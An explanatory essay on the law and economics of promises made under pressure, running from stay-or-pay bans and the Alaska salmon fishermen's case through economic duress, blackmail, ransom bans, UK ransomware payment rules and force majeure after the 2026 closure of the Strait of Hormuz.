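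The current text, published by CalMatters (2026), forbids employers from making workers pay a debt, fee or penalty because their employment has ended. An employer who does so owes each worker their actual loss or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. Exceptions include approved apprenticeships and some tuition agreements. An employer can recover tuition fees only if the worker studied at an outside institution for a degree that the job did not require. The amount must fall in proportion to the time worked, and a worker dismissed without misconduct owes nothing.

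Employers can still pay a signing bonus and ask for part of it back if the worker leaves within two years, but they must let the worker choose to receive it at the end of that period instead. A worker who chooses this and leaves early doesn't receive the bonus but owes nothing. The incentive to stay is much the same, although the choice is of little use to someone who needs the money immediately, as Bailey did.

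The exception for tuition is narrow and would not cover the trucking company's courses, because a commercial driving licence is not a degree and the job requires it. The California Hospital Association's *AB 692 (Kalra, D-San Jose)* opposed the bill because it would void repayment terms for voluntary training and relocation costs. If employers respond by offering less training, some of the workers the law protects will be worse off. The bill's supporters can answer that employers could still use raises or bonuses to keep the people they train.

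The ban originally covered contracts signed from 1 January 2026. On 30 September 2026 the governor approved an amendment, AB 1697, that moved the date to 1 January 2027. The legislature wanted to give employers another year to rewrite their contracts. The amendment also cancelled the 2026 version retrospectively and ended pending claims under it. A worker who signed a stay-or-pay clause in March 2026, when the law prohibited it, therefore cannot rely on the ban even after the new date, and has to challenge the clause under other laws.

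New York's Trapped at Work Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, banned any agreement that makes a worker pay for leaving before a stated time. According to Littler's *New York Legislature Introduces Chapter Amendment Trapped Work Act*, Hochul was concerned that the text would prohibit some voluntary tuition schemes that benefit workers. In February 2026 she signed amendments that limited the Act to employees, added exceptions and delayed it.

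Lawyers disagree about when the delay ends. Lada and Param (2026), in *New York Amends Trapped at Work Act*, give the starting date as 13 February 2027, a year after the amendments. Tomezsko, Shea and Woodruff (2026), in *New York Amends 'Trapped at Work' Act, Extends Effective Date*, give 19 December 2026, a year after Hochul signed the original Act. The earlier date seems more likely because Littler describes the version of the amendment introduced in January as changing the Act's starting date from "immediately" to one year after the Act became law.

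## The Alaskan salmon fishermen of 1902: promises made under threat

Because courts will not order people to work, workers can threaten to stop when their employer needs them most. Salmon fishermen did this in May 1900 at Pyramid Harbor, a remote cannery in Alaska, and got a promise of higher pay. Their lawsuit over that promise, *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), became a standard case in American contracts courses and a favourite example of a hold-up.

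The men had signed on in San Francisco that spring. Most were promised $50 for the season and others $60, plus two cents for each red salmon they caught. They agreed to sail the company's ship to Alaska and back, load and unload it, and fish. A few weeks after arriving, they stopped work and demanded $100 instead. The salmon run lasted only about 45 days, and the company could not find other fishermen that season. The superintendent, Hugh Murray, agreed to the demand on 22 May. Back in San Francisco, the company paid only what it had originally promised. The fishermen took the money under protest and sued for the rest.

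At the trial the fishermen argued that the company had broken the contract first by giving them rotten nets. Judge John De Haven did not believe them, but he awarded each man the extra $50. He reasoned that the company could have sued the men when they refused to work, but had chosen to make a new contract instead. In May 1902 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision. The fishermen had promised only the work they already owed, so the company had received nothing in return for its promise of an extra $50. Without something in return, which lawyers call consideration, the promise was not binding. The judges also quoted a Minnesota decision, under which someone who demands more pay for work already owed "takes an unjustifiable advantage of the necessities of the other party".

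### Were the nets rotten?

De Haven thought it a "self-evident fact" that the company would supply good nets, because its profits depended on the catch. *A Fish Story* (Threedy, Utah Law Review, 2001) questions this, based on the trial transcript and the company's records. It makes the fishermen's refusal to work much easier to understand, though it does not try to prove that they should have won.

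Each year the company put new mesh in the top half of its nets and moved the previous year's top half to the bottom. Fishermen testified that they could tear the old mesh with two fingers. Murray answered that the salmon at Pyramid Harbor swam in a layer of muddy river water, six or seven feet deep, that floated on the sea water, so the bottom of a net caught nothing. If he was right, the nets were good enough. But most of the men were Italian immigrants, few spoke English and most had never fished there, so they may honestly have believed that the company had cheated them.

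The company may also have cared less about the catch than De Haven assumed. It could not preserve fish that were waiting to be canned. It had bought supplies that year for 55,000 cases of salmon and packed 55,601. It also bought about 217,000 fish that season from the local Chilkat and Chilkoot people. Threedy suggested that the men were also angry because two small canneries had just opened nearby and both paid more. One of them offered $80 for the season and five cents a fish for each two-man boat, compared with four cents a fish for each boat at Pyramid Harbor.

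Threedy doubted that the company was ever at the fishermen's mercy. It ran 18 canneries in Alaska and made a net profit of about $770,000 in 1900, of which Pyramid Harbor contributed roughly $59,000. The fishermen depended on the company for food, and the man who ran the messhouse refused to feed them during the stoppage until Murray intervened.

But a company that can survive a loss may still have no reasonable way to avoid it. The fish from local suppliers, at about 11 salmon to a case, would have filled only about a third of the cases packed that year. The company could have sued the fishermen for the rest, but they had no money to pay damages. The raise came to about $4,000 in all, so giving in was by far the cheaper choice, whoever was to blame for the dispute.

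### From consideration to duress

The fishermen lost under the rule about consideration, but that rule applies whether or not anyone used pressure. Under the same rule, an employee may be unable to enforce a raise that the employer offered gladly. A well-advised party can also get around the rule by promising some small extra task in return.

De Haven had relied on *Goebel v. Linn* (1882), in which an ice company had promised to supply Michigan brewers for at most $2 a ton. Halfway through the contract, it demanded $3.50. The brewers' beer would spoil without ice, and they could not get ice elsewhere, so they agreed to the increase but later refused to pay it. Michigan's highest court enforced the higher price. It imagined that the local ice crop had failed, and that the brewers had preferred to keep their supplier in business rather than sue a ruined company.

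Richard Posner later contrasted the two cases, arguing that the ice company faced a real change in its costs while the fishermen exploited a temporary monopoly. The distinction is useful, but Threedy pointed out that Posner treated the failure of the ice crop as a fact when the court had only supposed it.

American law has moved towards Posner's distinction. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, parties to a sale of goods can change their contract without fresh consideration, but they must act in good faith. For contracts generally, the Restatement supports enforcing a change that is fair given circumstances the parties did not anticipate. English judges relaxed their own rule in 1989, when the Court of Appeal enforced a building contractor's promise of extra money to a carpenter in financial trouble. The contractor benefited in practice from having the work finished, and the carpenter had not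 threatened anyone.

Once a promise of more money can bind without fresh consideration, courts need another way to deal with promises made under threat. English judges had long set aside contracts made under threats of violence, but they first recognised economic duress in the 1970s. In one early case, a shipyard demanded 10% more for a tanker after the dollar lost value. The judge found duress, but the buyer lost because it had waited too long to complain.

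To escape a contract for duress, a person must now show that the other side made an illegitimate threat, that the threat caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative to giving in. The usual example is a threat to break an existing contract. The American test is similar. Under both tests the contract is voidable, meaning the victim can choose whether to keep it.

Alaska Packers would probably still win under this test if the nets were sound. But an honest mistake about the nets might help the fishermen in an American court, because under the Restatement, a threat to break a contract is improper when it violates the duty of good faith.

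### A threat to stop selling tickets

Threats of crime, such as a kidnapper's demand for ransom, are plainly illegitimate. Threats to do something lawful are harder to judge because ordinary bargaining is full of them, as when a shopkeeper refuses to sell below the marked price. The leading English decision on lawful threats is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021).

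Times Travel was a small family travel agency in Birmingham. It sold almost only tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), then the only airline with direct flights from Britain. By 2012 many agents were claiming that PIA owed them commission. In September PIA gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract at the end of October, and cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The cut would soon have put the agency out of business, but the contract allowed it. PIA then offered a new contract, under which the agency would give up all its claims to past commission. One of the agency's two directors asked to take a draft away for legal advice, and PIA refused. The agency signed a week after the cut.

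The trial judge later decided that PIA had owed the basic commission of 9%, a claim of about £1.2 million before interest and deductions. But he had no reason to doubt that PIA had genuinely believed it didn't owe this commission. All five Supreme Court judges held that Times Travel was bound by the new contract.

The judges in 2021 agreed that a lawful threat can sometimes amount to duress. In a case from 1866, a bank had implied to a father that it would prosecute his son for forgery unless he took on the son's debts, and the House of Lords released the father. The 2021 judges disagreed about how far to extend this to business. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Burrows would have set aside an agreement if one side deliberately made the other more vulnerable and then demanded something in bad faith. By bad faith he meant that the party did not genuinely believe it was owed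 what it claimed, or did not believe it had a defence to the claim it wanted the other side to drop. Times Travel lost on this test because PIA genuinely believed it had a defence.

Lord Hodge, with whom the other three judges agreed, wanted proof of something more reprehensible. One of his examples was a dispute over shipping scrap metal to China. The shipowners had broken their contract by hiring the ship to someone else, but they promised a substitute and full compensation, so the customer did not look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners refused to provide the substitute unless the customer dropped its claims.

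Lord Hodge noted that English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and no rule against using superior bargaining power, and he thought it was for Parliament to control monopolies. He also thought that a test based on what a company really believed would make commercial deals less certain, and that few victims could meet it. These are good reasons for caution, but it is uncomfortable that PIA could apparently have used its monopoly to avoid paying the commission even if it had known that it owed the money.

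The fishermen had promised to work for a whole season, whereas PIA had promised Times Travel little more than a month's notice. Times Travel had built its business on that short commitment, and duress law did not entitle it to a longer one.

Courts elsewhere are also cautious about lawful threats. Courts in New South Wales have refused to treat them as duress at all. In New Zealand, a shareholder with 6.2% of a company refused to join a profitable sale unless he got considerably more than his proportionate share, and the Court of Appeal let him keep the money. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court considered Ukraine's claim that it had accepted a $3 billion loan from Russia in December 2013 under duress. The court held that Russia's trade restrictions were not illegitimate pressure under English law, but it let Ukraine go to trial on whether Russia had threatened to use force.

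### When the victim would rather pay

People who give in to a threat usually do so because the alternative looks worse. In *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) argued that cancelling the agreement can therefore hurt the people the law is meant to protect. They thought courts should judge a threat to break a contract only by whether it was credible, meaning that the person who made it would have carried it out if the other side had refused.

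In the earlier machine example, the price is 100 and the buyer values the machine at 150. The seller expected to build it for 80, but the cost rises to 130. The seller is also close to bankruptcy, so a buyer who sued for the full 50 in damages would collect only 10. The seller loses 30 by delivering at the old price and 10 by breaching, so it will breach unless the price goes up by at least 20. The buyer can expect only 10 from a breach, so it will pay up to 140. Suppose they settle on 125.

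If courts enforce the new price, the buyer gets the machine and gains 25. If courts cancel it, the seller expects to receive only 100, so it does not deliver and the buyer collects 10. The right to cancel therefore leaves the buyer 15 worse off, and the machine is not built even though it is worth more than it would cost to build.

Now suppose the cost is still 80 and the seller is bluffing. It earns 20 by delivering at the old price and loses 10 by breaching, so it will deliver even if the buyer refuses to pay more. A buyer who believes the threat pays an extra 25 for nothing. If courts will cancel the higher price, the seller has no reason to demand it.

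| | Cost has risen to 130 | Cost is still 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers at 100 | −30 | 20 |
| Seller breaches | −10 | −10 |
| Buyer's gain if the court enforces a price of 125 | 25 | 25 |
| Buyer's gain if the court will cancel it | 10 | 50 |

A buyer often can't see the seller's costs, and so can't tell whether a threat to breach is real or a bluff. Suppose the two are equally likely. If courts always cancel the higher price, the buyer gains an average of 30. If they always enforce it, the buyer does best to refuse it and risk a breach, which also gives an average of 30. If courts enforce it only when the threat was real, the average rises to 37.5.

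This is a serious criticism of the usual test for duress. A threatened buyer with a reasonable alternative would normally have taken it, so a court that cancels every agreement made without an alternative will cancel nearly all agreements made under threat. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cited *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), in which a maker of brake parts was losing money and told a customer that it would shut down unless its prices rose by 30%. The customer agreed to that increase and then to another, but later refused to pay either. The court sided with the customer because the customer could not have found other parts in time. But the supplier's board had already decided to close the business, and the supplier seems to have stayed open only because of the increases. If the supplier had expected to lose in court, the customer would probably have had no brake parts.

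### Telling a real threat from a bluff

Judges who adopted this approach would have to decide what one side would have done if the other had refused. The seller holds most of the evidence about its own costs. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suggested that courts could look for simpler signs, such as impending bankruptcy or a market change that makes the contract unprofitable.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also argued that some mistakes by courts would do little harm. In the example, the seller needs at least 20 more to deliver. If courts fail to recognise one real cost increase in five, the seller will ask for at least 25 more, because it expects to keep only four-fifths of the extra money on average. The buyer can accept this because it expects to get the extra money back one time in five. Mistakenly accepting that a seller's costs have risen is more damaging, because it encourages other sellers whose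 costs have not risen to demand more. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledged this, but thought that an imperfect test of credibility would still be better than the law of duress.

It is hard to tell whether the fishermen would have carried out their threat. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar thought that, on the usual account, the men were bluffing. If they had refused to fish, they would have been stuck in Alaska without most of their pay, which averaged $184 at Pyramid Harbor in the following season. At least one of them, George Bataillou, did leave and travel back to San Francisco, but that is weak evidence of what more than 80 others would have done. The men might also have found it humiliating to return to work for $50 after announcing that they wouldn't.

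On this last difficulty, Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, argued that making a threat can strongly affect whether the person carries it out, so even a threat contrived to extract a concession can be credible. He contrasted such threats with warnings of what would have happened even if no threat had been possible. The seller whose costs rise to 130 is giving a warning. The fishermen had presumably gone to Alaska to fish, so their threat looks contrived even if they had come to mean it by May. This distinction is more helpful than credibility alone, but courts must still work out what would have happened without the threat, which may be no easier.

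If courts enforce agreements made under credible threats, people may take steps to make their threats credible. A seller might take on debt so that it could not pay damages, or choose not to line up a second source of materials. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, argued that victims should be able to cancel agreements that result from such efforts if the only purpose was to transfer wealth rather than create it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar had acknowledged the problem and thought that courts could disregard any avoidable cost increases they could identify.

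Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also addressed the usual worry about hold-ups, that enforcing the higher price discourages buyers from investing in preparation. They argued that cancelling the higher price doesn't protect the investment if the seller then fails to deliver. A buyer that has spent 10 on a foundation ends up 15 ahead if courts enforce the price of 125, but only breaks even if they cancel it and the seller breaches.

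In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accepted that cancelling agreements can help victims if it deters people from making threats. Deterrence works only if people know the rule and believe courts will apply it. On 24 June 1902, less than a month after the Ninth Circuit's decision, 700 fishermen at Bristol Bay in western Alaska went on strike to raise their pay from two cents a fish to three. Their employer gave in after four days but refused to pay the increase at the end of the season and, according to Threedy, won in court. The *Coast Seamen's Journal* advised fishermen to bargain in San Francisco before they signed.

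The argument for enforcement is strongest for a supplier like Galtaco, whose accounts and board decisions can show that it was about to close. It is much weaker for the fishermen, because the cost of catching salmon had not obviously changed and nobody could check what they would have done.

### Contracts that forbid changes

Refusing to enforce any renegotiated deal would remove the reward for threats, but it would also prevent honest changes. In the 1960s a refuse collector in Newport, Rhode Island, had a five-year contract with the city. The city usually gained 20 to 25 homes a year, but it unexpectedly gained about 400, and he asked for an extra $10,000 a year. The city council agreed. A local taxpayer challenged the increase, and Rhode Island's highest court upheld it in *Angel v. Murray* (1974). If the law had forbidden the change, the collector would have had to work for less than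 the job was worth or break the contract.

Parties who worry more about hold-ups than about honest changes might prefer to include a clause forbidding changes to the contract. But the same two parties can later agree to drop the clause. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, thought this unavoidable. "Those who make a contract, may unmake it," he wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919). He reasoned that a clause against oral changes is a term like any other, so an oral agreement can remove it.

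The UK Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). Rock rented offices in London from MWB under a contract that required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. Rock fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments, and the trial judge found that an MWB employee had orally agreed to a new schedule. MWB then locked Rock out and sued for the arrears. The Court of Appeal held that the oral agreement had also set aside the requirement for writing, much as Cardozo would have.

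The Supreme Court reversed this decision and held that the original schedule still applied. Lord Sumption argued that people free to make contracts should also be free to restrict how they can change them. Such clauses help companies by preventing disputes about what somebody said and letting managers control who can alter a contract. Lord Sumption left room for an exception where one side had led the other to rely on an informal change, but said this would take more than the informal promise itself. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties could drop such a clause orally if they made it clear they were doing so. New York's legislature has also moved away from Cardozo's rule, with a statute that generally enforces clauses against oral changes.

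Even the English decision concerns only the form of a change. The parties can still alter anything in their contract, including the clause about signatures, if both sign the change. Such a clause would have done little for Alaska Packers, since a superintendent who needs fishermen immediately can easily sign a written change.

In *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997), the American law professor Christine Jolls argued for stronger clauses against modification, because people can benefit from committing themselves not to change a contract, even by mutual consent. One reason is protection against hold-ups. Economists have also pointed to contracts meant to encourage effort. Suppose a business owner promises a manager a share of next year's profit. Once the work is done but before the results are in, a cautious manager might gladly exchange the uncertain share for a smaller fixed sum, and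 the owner would save money by agreeing. But a manager who expects this exchange has less reason to work hard, so they might both gain by ruling it out from the start.

Common-law courts give the owner and the manager no reliable way to do this. They could promise to pay a third person a large sum if they ever change the contract, but they could then offer that person a smaller sum to release them. Software that neither side can alter might bind them more reliably, even when both have a good reason to change the contract. If the machine contract ran on such software and the seller's costs rose to 130, the buyer could not offer 125, and the seller would not deliver.

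## Ransom and extortion: threats the criminal law forbids

The right to cancel a promise made under threat is little use against kidnappers, who usually collect the ransom before releasing the hostage and so have no need to sue for it. A family can try to recover the money, but only after the police have found the kidnapper. Suppose a ransom is 100 and the police catch one kidnapper in five. If each kidnapper they caught only had to return the money, kidnappers would still keep 80 on average. To remove that profit, the law has to give those caught an additional punishment as bad as losing another 400.

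The criminal law therefore punishes the threat itself. English law calls the offence blackmail, whether the threat is to break someone's legs or to reveal a secret. Under the Theft Act 1968, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause a loss, and it carries up to 14 years in prison. American lawyers more often call threats of violence extortion and reserve "blackmail" for threats to reveal something.

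### Debts that violence enforces

A threat of violence can also make a borrower's promise believable. In *Perez v. United States* (1971), a loan shark named Perez lent $1,000 to Miranda, the owner of a new butcher's shop, who agreed to repay $105 a week for 14 weeks, or $1,470 in all. After a few weeks Perez raised the payments to $130. He later lent another $2,000 and raised the payments again, eventually to $500 a week or more. When Miranda objected, Perez told him about a customer who had refused to pay and ended up in hospital. Miranda sold the shop, and Perez kept demanding money.

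The US Supreme Court upheld Perez's conviction under a 1968 statute, now sections 892 to 894 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The statute makes it a crime to make or finance a loan if both sides understand, when the loan is made, that a missed payment could lead to violence. A lender can be guilty of making such a loan without having threatened anyone. The statute also makes it a crime to collect any debt, including a lawful one, by violence or other criminal harm. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

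The ban will leave some people unable to get a loan, because fear of the lender can secure a loan when the borrower has nothing else to offer. But nobody could review what Perez charged, whereas a court can refuse to enforce an excessive penalty clause. Perez could demand more from Miranda every week, and the original terms gave Miranda no protection.

### The blackmail puzzle

Blackmail is harder to explain as a crime when the threat is to do something lawful than when it is to commit violence, which is a crime even if nobody asks for money. In 2009 Joe Halderman, a television producer, demanded $2 million from the talk-show host David Letterman in return for not using a screenplay about Letterman's affairs with members of his staff. Halderman could lawfully have written about the affairs, and people may lawfully ask each other for money. His lawyer said he was just selling a screenplay,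 but Halderman pleaded guilty to attempted grand larceny in 2010, and the court sent him to jail for six months.

One explanation is that blackmail wastes effort. Ronald Coase made a version of this argument in a 1988 lecture, and Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman developed it in 1993. Suppose someone spends 200 digging up a secret and the victim pays 300 to keep it quiet. The blackmailer gains 100 and the victim loses 300, so together they are 200 worse off, and the public has learned nothing. A journalist who spends the same 200 at least produces a story. Some blackmailers come across a secret by chance, but legalising their demands would still encourage others to go looking, and courts would struggle to tell the two apart.

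James Lindgren, an American law professor, argued in 1984 that blackmailers bargain with something that belongs to other people. If an accountant discovers a fraud and sells his silence to the thief, he is trading on the interests of the company and the police, who would want to know. The argument works well for secrets about crimes, but less well where outsiders are merely curious, as most of Letterman's audience presumably were.

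George Fletcher, another law professor, emphasised in 1993 that blackmailers can make further demands. They still know the secret after the victim has paid, so the victim remains in their power. This is a commitment problem, and the law could in principle solve it by enforcing the blackmailer's promise of silence, as it enforces many confidentiality agreements. The argument about waste explains why it should not, since victims would pay more for a binding promise and searching for secrets would become more profitable.

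### What a hostage can promise

Ransom presents no such puzzle, since kidnapping is a crime whether or not anyone demands money. But a hostage may badly want to make a binding promise to pay later or to keep quiet. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that promises made out of fear are binding where no law forbids keeping them. The prisoner receives his life in return for the promised money, so both sides benefit. Hobbes thought that even a promise to pay a thief was binding "till the Civill Law discharge me".

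Modern law releases the victim from a ransom promise, but English courts once enforced some of these promises. In the eighteenth century, a privateer (a private ship licensed to attack enemy shipping) might release a captured merchant ship in exchange for its captain's written promise of a ransom, and keep a crew member as a hostage. English judges enforced such a promise for a French captor in *Ricord v Bettenham* (1765), even though the hostage had died. In 1782 Parliament banned British subjects from ransoming their ships. Captains lost a way of saving their cargoes, but enemy privateers now had to sail captured ships home and risk losing them on the way.

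Courts will not enforce a promise to conceal a serious crime, so Schelling's kidnapper, who would like to release his prisoner, cannot rely on a legally binding promise of silence. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something shameful or, if he had nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The prisoner's promise would then be believable because the kidnapper could blackmail him into keeping it.

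Kidnappers also have trouble making believable promises. In January 1988, members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, seized Cesare Casella in Pavia in northern Italy. According to *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), his family paid a billion lire that August, roughly a million euros in today's money. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and asked for another two billion. Casella was held for 743 days, until January 1990.

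A case from Reggio Calabria suggests that a hostage can sometimes promise to pay later. *Ordinanza 7/1994* (1994), a decision of Italy's Corte costituzionale (constitutional court), concerned a freed hostage who wanted the authorities to release his assets. A local judge suspected that he had promised the kidnappers a ransom and now meant to pay it. The kidnappers could believe such a promise if they could find him again, and it would then resemble Miranda's debt to Perez. The judge thought the law required him to release the assets once the kidnapping was over. The constitutional court replied that, if the facts justified it, the judge could still block the payment by using the ordinary power to seize property connected with a crime.

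### What a ban on paying changes

English courts will not enforce a promise to pay a ransom, but English law does not generally forbid paying one, except to terrorists or people under sanctions. A ban on paying is meant to remove the kidnapper's reason to make the threat. Suppose the kidnapper regards the effort and risk of a kidnapping as equivalent to losing 30, the ransom is 100, and the family regards the hostage's death as equivalent to losing 1,000.

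| What happens | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Family pays | 70 | −100 |
| Family cannot pay and hostage goes free | −30 | 0 |
| Family cannot pay and hostage dies | −30 | −1,000 |

If the kidnapper is certain that nobody can pay, he loses 30 whatever he does with the hostage, so he has no reason to take one, and the ban does families no harm. But if the ban stops only half of all payments, he still makes 20 on average, so the kidnappings continue. To make them unprofitable, the ban would have to stop more than 70% of payments.

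If a ban stops half of all ransom payments, and half of the hostages whose families can't pay die, the average loss to a victim's family rises from 100 to 300 (half of 100, plus a quarter of 1,000). The ban would therefore have to prevent more than two-thirds of kidnappings to reduce families' total losses. It could do this only by discouraging other kidnappers whose costs are higher.

A ban on ransom harms the families of hostages but protects people who might otherwise be kidnapped. That benefit may be large. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an estimate, from research on terrorist hostage-taking, that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. It also cites Walter Block and Patrick Tinsley's objection that a ban punishes the victim instead of the criminal. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's point about duress, that a victim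 facing a real threat may need to be able to give in, is strongest when someone's life is at stake.

A family might support a ban on ransom payments before a kidnapping and try to evade it afterwards, and a government that knows the hostage's name may want to make an exception. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* analyses the opposite policy, making payment easier. In its model, insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill. This may save lives, but insurance can also make kidnapping more common.

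Harsher punishment can also endanger hostages. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing a witness. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after the penalty for kidnapping rose. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalties for murder.

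### Italy's asset freeze

Italian magistrates could already choose to freeze a family's assets, as one did in the Casella case, but in January 1991 the government made the freeze compulsory. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991) requires a judge in a kidnapping case to freeze the property of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives who live with them. Parliament confirmed the decree that March. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. The constitutional court described the law's aim as preventing the crime or making it uneconomic.

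Kidnapping almost disappeared from Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. Barbieri and Mete's figures show an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984, about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, and few after that. Barbieri and Mete concluded that the freeze was not a turning point. Gangs were moving into the drugs trade, and kidnapping was becoming riskier. Casella's mother had chained herself up in a Calabrian town square to draw attention to her son, and politicians who feared for their seats wanted results. The police became better organised and more willing to shoot. At Luino, near the Swiss border, they killed all four members of a gang before it could take its victim.

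Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that people also went on paying ransoms after 1991, and that the state itself kept up secret contacts with kidnappers through intermediaries. Families whose accounts a magistrate had frozen often felt betrayed and looked for other ways to pay. In terms of the table, kidnappers had little reason to believe that no money would come.

Detotto and colleagues (2012) studied how long kidnappings lasted in Sardinia, using 134 cases from 1960 to 2010 in which the hostage survived. After 1991, kidnappings were either very short or very long, and the long ones averaged about 200 days. Both are plausible responses to an asset freeze. Kidnappers might settle for whatever cash a victim could get before the authorities found out, or wait while the family quietly borrowed from friends.

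Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings took place under the compulsory freeze, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. Detotto and colleagues reported that the law made very short kidnappings more common, but the effect in their regression was practically zero. They could not measure how the law affected the number of kidnappings. Their data also included only reported cases, and a family that wants to pay has a reason not to call the police. *Ransom Kidnapping*, a later encyclopedia entry by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, states that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnapping. That is a reasonable prediction, but Italy's experience is weak evidence for it because so much else changed at the same time.

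### Britain and ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for it. Most of the groups that use it against Britain for profit are based in Russia, where British police can't arrest them, so the government is trying to stop victims from paying. It had already barred its own departments from paying, and in January 2025 it consulted on extending the ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware* describes. It confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead.

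The ban is still not law. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would include the ban in its National Security Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals, and infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Medium-sized and large businesses will still be able to pay but will have to report attacks.

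The UK government has dropped its 2025 proposal to make organisations outside the ban tell officials before paying a ransom, which would have let it block payments that broke sanctions (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Under the new plan, these organisations have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it but disclose a payment only after making it.

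The ban should be easier to enforce than the Italian freeze. A council has accounts and auditors, and its managers are less likely to break the law for their computer files than parents are for a child. But for the ban to deter criminals, they have to know which victims it covers. The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

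Attackers often take whatever target they can get into, so a ransom ban that covers only some victims may not deter them. Suppose that an attack costs 5, every victim who is allowed to pay hands over 100, and the ban covers one victim in ten. An attacker who can't tell the victims apart sees the average profit fall from 95 to 85, and has no reason to stop. Hospitals and schools are easier to recognise. If attackers avoid them, Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* warns that they may turn to private companies instead.

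Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the ban's deterrent effect untested. A hospital that is attacked anyway will have to restore its systems without the criminals' help, and its patients may wait longer for treatment. If it has good backups, it may lose little by not paying. Where the criminals have also stolen medical records, payment would buy only a promise not to publish them, and the hospital could not check whether the criminals had kept a copy.

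## The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026: excuse when circumstances change

The law on threats deals with pressure that one person puts on another. A war that neither party started can also stop someone from keeping a promise, and a court may then have to decide who bears the loss. The 2026 war in the Persian Gulf raised this question for some of the world's largest energy contracts.

Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, Qatar supplied about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Nearly all of Qatar's LNG left from one industrial port, Ras Laffan, and passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel beside Iran. QatarEnergy, the state-owned producer, stopped making LNG on 2 March and declared force majeure two days later, telling customers that events outside its control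 excused it from delivering.

Iranian missiles then hit Ras Laffan on 18 and 19 March. They damaged two of the 14 production units and cut Qatar's export capacity by about 17%, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said the company would have to declare force majeure on some long-term contracts for up to five years.

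Companies that had promised to resell Qatari gas risked breaking their own contracts. Several sent force majeure notices to their customers, as DLA Piper's *LNG disputes emerge after disruption at Ras Laffan, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes.

Traffic did not recover after a ceasefire in April. Iran lifted its blockade in June but declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). By 25 November, tankers had berthed at Ras Laffan 36 times that month, 29 of them with their tracking signals off. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Qatari LNG Exports Set for Busiest Month Despited Increase in Insurance Costs* (2026) put exports at around 40% of their pre-war level. Rahman (2026), in *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, gave a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November, which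 is closer to half the 2025 monthly average.

Most buyers looked for gas elsewhere and kept their contracts. The Italian company Edison had lost 38 cargoes by late October and replaced 27 of them, according to LNG Industry's *Lessons from LNG disputes*. On 10 November the Polish company Orlen became the first buyer to cancel a contract.

### How a force majeure clause works

English law, which governs many energy contracts, has no general doctrine of force majeure. A supplier can rely on it only if the contract includes a force majeure clause, and the supplier must prove that the clause applies.

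The force majeure clause must cover the event. Many LNG contracts list war, hostilities and acts of state, so QatarEnergy probably had little difficulty meeting this requirement. But a clause may deal separately with production, loading and shipping. A seller whose plant is working but whose ships cannot leave needs a clause that covers shipping.

The event must also have caused the failure to deliver. If the clause applies only to events that "prevent" performance, higher costs are not enough. In a 2019 English case, a burst dam in Brazil had stopped a company from shipping iron ore, but the judges found that it would not have shipped the ore even without the accident, because the market had collapsed. Under the wording of its clause, the company had no excuse and owed about $20 million.

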